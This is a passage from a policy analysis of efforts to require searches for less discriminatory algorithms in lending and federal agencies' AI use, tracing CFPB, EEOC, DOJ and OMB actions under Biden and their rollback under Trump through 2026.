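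*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), by researchers at MIT and Cornell, addresses when a company may stop searching. It proposes that the company keep training models for as long as the expected reduction in disparity justifies another attempt, which still requires someone to decide how much a given reduction is worth.

The burden of this duty is hard to judge in general. A large bank that already builds hundreds of candidate models can add a comparison with fairly little extra work, but a small lender that buys a finished model may be unable to retrain it. Several experts told American Banker that lenders would game any precise targets regulators set for accuracy and fairness (*In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*).

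### What Upturn asked for and what agencies did

In their 2021 finance memo, Upturn and its partners had already asked financial regulators to encourage such searches. On 11 March 2022 Upturn, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC) and Zest AI, which makes software for lenders, wrote to the CFPB's director, Rohit Chopra. In NCRC's *CFPB Tools for Ensuring That Creditors Do Not Rely on Discriminatory Models* (2022), they asked the agency to make clear that it expected lenders to search for and adopt LDAs. They wanted it to use examinations, public guidance and, where lenders broke the law, enforcement.

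The groups were especially concerned about models already in use. A lender that replaced an old model with a fairer one might worry that regulators would treat the change as an admission that the old model was illegal. The groups asked the CFPB to say that it might look favourably on such replacements, and on lenders that accepted a somewhat less profitable model to reduce a disparity. They did not ask the agency to define an LDA or promise immunity.

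Zest disclosed that it had a commercial interest in the request. It had patented technology for finding LDAs, so a stronger expectation from the CFPB would probably have brought it customers. This does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason for caution about the signatories' statement that they had seen significant reductions in disparities.

In March 2023 Upturn told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, was asking how companies' use of personal data affects civil rights. It advises the president on technology policy and has no power to regulate lenders or employers.

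The CFPB moved a long way towards meeting the 2022 request. In spring 2023 Patrice Ficklin, who led its fair-lending office, told an NCRC conference that rigorous searches for less discriminatory alternatives were a critical part of compliance. In its 2024 fair-lending report, the agency said it had pressed lenders to make their models comply with the law. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, it published findings from examinations of credit card lenders. Examiners had used openly available software to build alternatives to the lenders' scoring models, and some of these appeared to reduce racial disparities while predicting about as well.

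None of this created a general legal duty. Lenders can learn an official's priorities from a speech, and an examiner's instruction applies to one institution and is usually confidential. Only a regulation would have bound every lender, and the CFPB never proposed one requiring LDA searches. The Consumer Federation of America was still asking for a mandate when American Banker wrote about the 2024 report. The CFPB's statements closely match the 2022 letter, but other consumer groups, fair-lending lawyers and software companies had asked for the same thing.

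The EEOC's non-binding guidance of May 2023 came closest to the language of the later article. The agency said that developing a hiring tool may produce several comparably effective algorithms, and warned that an employer could be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory one it had considered. This is narrower than a duty to search. Taken alone, it could discourage searching, since an employer that never looked would have no rejected alternative to justify.

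### How lenders test in practice

Lenders had been testing models for discrimination long before these letters. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders did this testing. Koepke and Hsu were again among the researchers. The team approached more than 100 people, partly through its own professional contacts, and interviewed no one from smaller lenders or state regulators. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how the testing works than of how common each practice is.

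Everyone interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team. The team typically ranks models by risk and reviews their variables for protected traits and close proxies. Models that approve or price loans are then tested for disparate impact. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally do not know applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses using a method the CFPB had publicised.

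If the test finds a disparity, many firms look for a less discriminatory algorithm. Most interviewees described removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. Several said this no longer works for complex AI models, in which other variables can carry much of the same information. A few firms instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within one or two per cent of the best performer.

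Fear of disparate-treatment claims makes the search harder. Many lenders keep demographic data, and sometimes the test results, from the people who build the models. One engineer said that developers would be told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its developers a tool that estimates bias but limited how often they could run it, in case they used repeated runs to work out applicants' demographics.

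Business executives usually decide whether to adopt an alternative. Some firms accept no loss of performance. One vendor thought this inconsistent, because lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 per cent over time before retraining it. Other firms put more effort into documenting a justification for the regulator than into finding a better model.

Regulators' examinations drove this work far more than private lawsuits did. "They do it because they're afraid of regulation," one vendor said. Bank examiners can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints. This supports the half of Upturn's proposal that would have regulators require the search in advance, but it is a problem for the other half, since a duty that matters only once someone sues might change little.

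One weakness of examinations is that a new administration can change what examiners look for. In 2025 the CFPB said in a memo that it would stop assessing lenders for bias "based solely on statistical evidence". Black and colleagues say this essentially ended the agency's reviews for disparate impact.

### The order against disparate impact and the CFPB's new rule

President Trump's order of April 2025 gave disparate-impact enforcement low priority, told agencies to review pending cases and existing settlements that relied on the doctrine, and directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state versions of it. Trump mainly argued that the threat of liability pushes companies to balance their results by race, which he considers unconstitutional.

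The CFPB proposed new rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in November 2025. It received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rules as proposed on 22 April 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The rules took effect on 21 July.

The CFPB says in *12 CFR Part 1002* that there is no disparate-impact liability under ECOA. A lender still breaks the rules if it uses a neutral criterion as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage a protected group. The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes. Upturn and its partners had asked in 2021 for clearer rules to help lenders offer such programmes.

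Other regulators have moved the same way. The FTC stopped bringing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

#### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026, together with another nonprofit and two companies that test lending models for bias. The plaintiffs argue in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Congress modelled ECOA on employment law that already covered disparate impact, and later rejected two bills to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB maintains that the statute's wording does not authorise disparate-impact claims, and that such claims can push lenders into racial balancing.

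The plaintiffs reply that the CFPB gave no example of balancing from five decades of enforcement. They add that credit is not zero-sum, since removing a needless barrier helps all borrowers. That is true of some barriers, such as a rule that undervalues non-taxable income. The argument is less convincing when a lender switches models, because two equally accurate models can approve different people (model multiplicity), so some applicants may be denied a loan that the old model would have approved.

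The two testing companies also allege that they have lost work as lenders respond to the rule. They have a financial stake, but the claim fits what lenders' staff said in the interviews about why their firms tested.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Boston on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The litigation was still under way then, three months after the rule took effect.

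#### What liability survives

ECOA itself has not changed, and borrowers can still sue under it. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read it to cover disparate impact, although the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders sued over recent lending decisions will probably use that defence.

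Mortgage borrowers have stronger legal protection because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. HUD's move to rescind its disparate-impact rule, which NFHA opposes, cannot undo that decision. Borrowers seeking credit cards or car loans cannot rely on the Fair Housing Act, so they depend more on ECOA and state law. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

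Some states still enforce the disparate-impact doctrine. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, after alleging among other things that the company had failed to test its AI lending models for disparate impact. In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections in lending, housing and employment, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

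The Mortgage Bankers Association sued that month to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Critics make much the same objection to choosing a model by its disparities, so a ruling for the association could also make it riskier to search for less discriminatory algorithms.

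## OMB's rules for federal agencies' own use of AI

Federal agencies use automated systems for tasks such as picking tax returns for audit and checking who qualifies for benefits, and the government can set conditions on that use without regulating any company. In 2020 Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies, to write guidance on their use of AI, including ways to reduce bias. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) reports that OMB had still not done so in 2022, when Congress repeated the instruction. The White House promised the guidance in May 2023. Upturn was therefore trying to shape a document that OMB already had to produce.

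### Four requests to President Biden

On 7 August 2023 Upturn, EPIC, the Algorithmic Justice League, Fight for the Future and the Data & Society Research Institute wrote to President Biden, whose staff were preparing an executive order on AI. They made four requests in Upturn's *Advancing Anti-Discrimination Testing in an Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and the Federal Register (2023) published it two days later.

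| What the groups asked for | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Agencies should consider rules or guidance that encourage or require companies to test for discrimination | Encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring the companies they oversee to check underwriting models for bias |
| Agencies should explore how companies can search for less discriminatory algorithms, and a working group should study the methods | Nothing on such searches in the order's civil-rights section |
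| The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division should have a technology office that tests for algorithmic discrimination | A meeting of federal civil-rights offices within 90 days |
| OMB should require agencies to test their own systems and search for less discriminatory algorithms | OMB to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety |

The two regulators were the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Biden's wording was weak, as was the groups' request, which asked only that agencies "consider" their options. He was firmer with HUD, giving it 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening and digital housing advertising. Upturn and its partners had asked HUD in 2021 to act on both.

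OMB's guidance closely matches Upturn's recommendations, but many other groups made similar ones. The five groups noted in their letter that many civil-rights organisations had already asked the White House to make the AI Bill of Rights binding, partly through OMB. The Leadership Conference and its allies had done so in June. OMB published its draft two days after Biden signed the order, so its staff must have written much of it beforehand.

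Friedler and Selbst trace OMB's rules to a decade of work by advocates, academics and companies, which led to the AI Bill of Rights and, through it, to the memorandum. Their account is partly first-hand, because Sorelle Friedler helped write the AI Bill of Rights at the White House and contributed to the memorandum. It supports the claim that the civil-rights movement as a whole influenced the rules, but they don't credit any single group.

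### The Justice Department

To catch discrimination, the government has for decades sent undercover testers to landlords and lenders to see whether they treat similar applicants differently. The technology office mattered to Upturn because the five groups wanted the Civil Rights Division to develop an equivalent method for software, including sound ways to infer a person's race when nobody has recorded it.

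The division held the first meeting under Biden's order in January 2024. On 1 February, Upturn and nine other organisations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland that more was needed. Their *Letter to DOJ re: AI Executive Order* (2024) asked for a joint policy statement explaining how agencies would decide whether an algorithm discriminates unlawfully. The CFPB, the EEOC, the FTC and the Justice Department had declared in 2023 that existing law covers automated systems, but their declaration did not specify what companies had to do.

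The groups also wanted a working group on testing and monthly progress meetings with outsiders. They urged enforcement agencies to make companies collect demographic data, test their systems and search for less discriminatory algorithms.

The groups got little of this. The Justice Department announced that five more departments had joined the 2023 declaration in April 2024, but the groups had just called for something more detailed. By October the division had hired a computer scientist, Laura Edelson, as chief technologist to expand its capacity for AI enforcement. Her appointment was the nearest thing to the technology office that Upturn had requested. At the October meeting, she and technologists from other agencies discussed how to audit algorithms for bias, according to the Justice Department. The law firm Mintz (2024) observed that officials announced no specific enforcement actions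 or policies there.

The division's archived web page, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Rights*, lists its guidance and cases up to early 2025 but no joint policy statement of the kind the groups wanted. Staff departures also put at risk any capacity the division had built. About 75 per cent of its roughly 400 career attorneys had left by September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Civil Rights Hires Shift to Trump-Aligned Lawyers* (2025).

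### The draft and Upturn's comment

OMB's draft already contained much of what Upturn wanted. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, proposed special rules for "rights-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output serves as a basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. Agencies would have to test whether such a system performed significantly differently across demographic groups and address harmful disparities. They should not use the system if they could not reduce a disparity adequately.

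Upturn (2023) sent its comment on 5 December, the last day of the comment period. It praised these provisions and said it was critical that OMB keep them. OMB kept them in the final text, but this is weak evidence of Upturn's influence, although defending a provision can matter when others want it removed. Whether OMB made the changes Upturn requested is better evidence.

Among other requests, Upturn wanted OMB to say explicitly that agencies needed a process for finding less discriminatory algorithms and another for deciding when to adopt them. Otherwise, an agency told to "address" a disparity might adjust a cutoff score or add a human reviewer without comparing alternative models.

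Upturn also worried about waivers. Each agency would have a Chief AI Officer, who could waive a requirement if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Upturn thought it should almost never be possible to argue that testing a system endangers people's rights, and proposed that the officer consult civil-rights officials before claiming that compliance would increase risks to rights. It also suggested that OMB count an impediment as unacceptable only if compliance would divert so much staff time that the agency risked failing in its core mission.

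Upturn's other requests concerned public documentation and demographic data. It wanted agencies to publish in their annual AI inventories how they had tested each system, how they had searched for alternatives, and why they considered the remaining disparity acceptable. People affected by a system could then challenge the agency's reasoning.

### Inferring race to test tax audits

Some agencies do not record people's race, so Upturn asked OMB to require them to look for safe ways to collect or infer it for disparity testing, unless a statute expressly prohibited this. Under its proposal, an agency that wanted to skip the test would have to name the legal barrier and explain in writing why no other method would work. Upturn noted that the CFPB, the FTC, the EEOC, the Treasury and the Medicare agency had all inferred race or ethnicity for research or analysis.

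Its main example was the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not systematically collect taxpayers' race. In a 2023 study of tax audits, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's first name, surname and location to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black, a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding.

In a simplified example, half the people with a taxpayer's surname are Black, so the odds that the taxpayer is Black start at one to one. If the taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among everyone else, the odds become two to one. If Black people are also three times as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's neighbourhood, the odds become six to one, a probability of about 86 per cent. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.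 The estimate will be wrong for many individuals, but researchers can combine thousands of these probabilities to compare audit rates between groups without deciding what race any one taxpayer is.

The researchers found that the disparity depended heavily on what the model predicted. A model that predicted whether someone had underpaid at all selected a disproportionate number of Black and lower-income people. When the model predicted the amount of unpaid tax instead, the selection shifted towards higher-income taxpayers, more of whom were white.

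For example, one taxpayer might have an 80 per cent chance of owing an extra $500, and another a 30 per cent chance of owing an extra $20,000. A model that ranks people by the likelihood of any underpayment would put the first taxpayer higher, but ranking by expected unpaid tax would reverse the order, because the first taxpayer's expected underpayment is $400 and the second's is $6,000.

This strongly supports testing, because the researchers needed the inferred data to measure the racial disparity and check that the alternative model reduced it. It supports Upturn's claim about equally accurate models less directly, since the two models predict different things. Whether the alternative serves the IRS "as well" depends on whether the agency mainly wants to recover money or to catch as many underpayers as possible. Auditing people with complicated finances may also take more staff time. The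 IRS would have to choose openly between these goals, which is arguably the most useful result of the test.

### What OMB changed

OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. OMB explained its decisions and responded to the 208 submissions it had received in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024). The document attributes suggestions to unnamed "commenters", so it cannot be used to credit Upturn with any particular change.

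Upturn had the most success on waivers. It had asked for waivers to be public and to state a justification, and OMB added a requirement that agencies publish a summary of each waiver with the reasons for it. OMB also listed suggestions for periodic reviews, time limits and abolishing waivers. Its new requirement that agencies certify every year that each waiver is still valid looks more like an answer to the request for periodic reviews, which Upturn had not made. OMB left both grounds for a waiver in place, did not define an unacceptable impediment and did not require consultation with the Justice Department.

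OMB went against Upturn on demographic data. Some commenters had said that the rules on collecting information from the public would make the tests difficult, while others opposed more collection because of the privacy risks. OMB said it had adjusted the memorandum to focus on what agencies could do with "data to which they have ready access". Agencies still had to assess disparities across demographic groups, but OMB did not instruct them to obtain the missing data. An agency in the IRS's position could have concluded that it had no data to test with.

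OMB's final wording required agencies to stop using a system for decisions if they could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination. The draft had used "should not" instead of "must", but its wording was broader. As in the draft, OMB recommended but did not require that agencies check for information acting as a proxy for a protected trait. It did not add explicit language on searching for less discriminatory algorithms.

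OMB asked agencies to look for disparities in a model's "performance", and gave accuracy, precision and reliability as examples. A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still select one of them far more often, and Upturn had wanted agencies to compare selection rates too. The memorandum's separate duty to monitor for discrimination could cover differences in selection rates, but a cautious agency might have tested only what OMB had listed.

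OMB also narrowed the definition of rights-impacting AI. The draft covered systems whose output served as "a basis" for a decision, and Upturn had praised that breadth. The final version required "a principal basis", which lets an agency argue that a score was only one of several factors its staff considered. Some commenters had complained that the draft definitions would cover harmless uses.

OMB rejected calls to make agencies publish source code, training data and fuller explanations of their systems, citing the many laws that already limit disclosure. It did recommend, but not require, that agencies publish, where the law allows, the documents behind a decision about whether they could reduce a risk of discrimination. This was part of what Upturn wanted.

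Enforcement was another weak point. Some commenters wanted OMB to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to this. It also moved the deadline from 1 August to 1 December 2024 after many commenters called the earlier date unrealistic. The delay hurt the testing rules, because a new administration took office seven weeks after the new deadline.

### The Trump administration's replacement

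President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. On 3 April OMB's new director, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. Biden's testing requirements had been in force for four months, and agencies could have obtained extensions of up to a year, so the requirements had little time to change any system.

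| | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | A single category, "high-impact" AI, with largely the same coverage |
| Disparities between groups | Agencies must assess them and reduce harmful ones | Lower priority, with a general aim of mitigating unlawful discrimination |
| Testing | Before use, in realistic conditions | Before use |
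| Risks the agency cannot reduce | Stop using the system | Stop using the system |
| Waivers | Certified every year and summarised publicly, with reasons | Reported publicly, with reasons |
| People harmed by a decision | Human review and possible remedy, where practicable | Remedies or appeals |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |

Friedler and Selbst were struck by how much of the earlier policy survived in M-25-21. The memo still covers simple statistical models as well as advanced AI, which fits the argument Paul and Yu made in 2022 about older scoring tools. Agencies must still appoint Chief AI Officers and publish inventories of their systems, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* noted. Public reporting of waivers also remained, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. That was the change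 that had come closest to one of Upturn's requests.

This continuity is mostly in the administrative structure. Upturn had cared most about comparing results across groups, and Friedler and Selbst name the lower priority of bias and equity as one of the two biggest changes. M-25-21 still refers to "unlawful discrimination", but the administration reads that phrase narrowly. Later in April, in the order printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump described disparate-impact liability itself as unlawful. Officials who accept that view have little reason to look for unintended differences in results between groups.

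OMB also dropped election systems and many education tools, including software that detects cheating or influences admissions, from the list of uses it presumes to be high-impact. Such a system can still qualify as high-impact under the general definition, but agencies no longer presume that it does. M-25-21 directs agencies to let their heads delegate risk acceptance to other officials, whereas under M-24-10 a Chief AI Officer could not delegate the power to grant waivers.

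Agencies had a year to document that they followed the new practices, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Each agency's Chief AI Officer oversees its compliance. Outsiders depend largely on the inventories and waiver reports to judge whether a system passed a serious test, and the agency decides how informative those documents are.

### Whether testing can legitimise a harmful system

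Another objection to both memoranda, and to Upturn's approach in general, is that a disparity test takes a system's purpose for granted. If the system passes, the agency can present the result as proof that it is fair, which may make the system harder to get rid of.

For example, suppose a state Medicaid program uses an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people receive each week, and it cuts the average from 40 hours to 28 for Black and white recipients alike. There is no racial disparity, but people who need help eating or washing have lost an average of 12 hours of care a week. Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm would not restore those hours.

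OMB's rules would not have applied to this case anyway. OMB declined to extend them to state and local governments that run federally funded programmes. It also defined AI to exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so a fixed formula for allocating care would not count as AI even if a federal agency used it.

Some commenters wanted OMB to ban uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB refused, saying that the memorandum dealt with their concerns while allowing beneficial uses of AI. People who think the police should not use software to predict crime at all would see instructions for testing that software as permission to use it.

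Testing was only one of the requirements in M-24-10. Agencies also had to consult affected communities, and could not use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. After some commenters complained that the draft promoted AI too eagerly, OMB added that an agency unable to measure the benefits should show that AI was better suited to the task than the alternatives. An agency that applied these rules honestly could have rejected the home-care algorithm even if testing had found no disparity. But agencies made these judgments themselves, and the "independent" reviewer could be another office in the same agency.

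Refusing to test does not stop an agency from using a system, and it leaves the people affected with less evidence against it. In the tax example, testing the model led the researchers to question its purpose, and they found a different purpose that reduced the disparity. This was possible because the IRS has to audit someone and the question was whom. Testing can do much less for people when a system rations something they all need. A larger budget, a right to appeal or a ban may serve them better.
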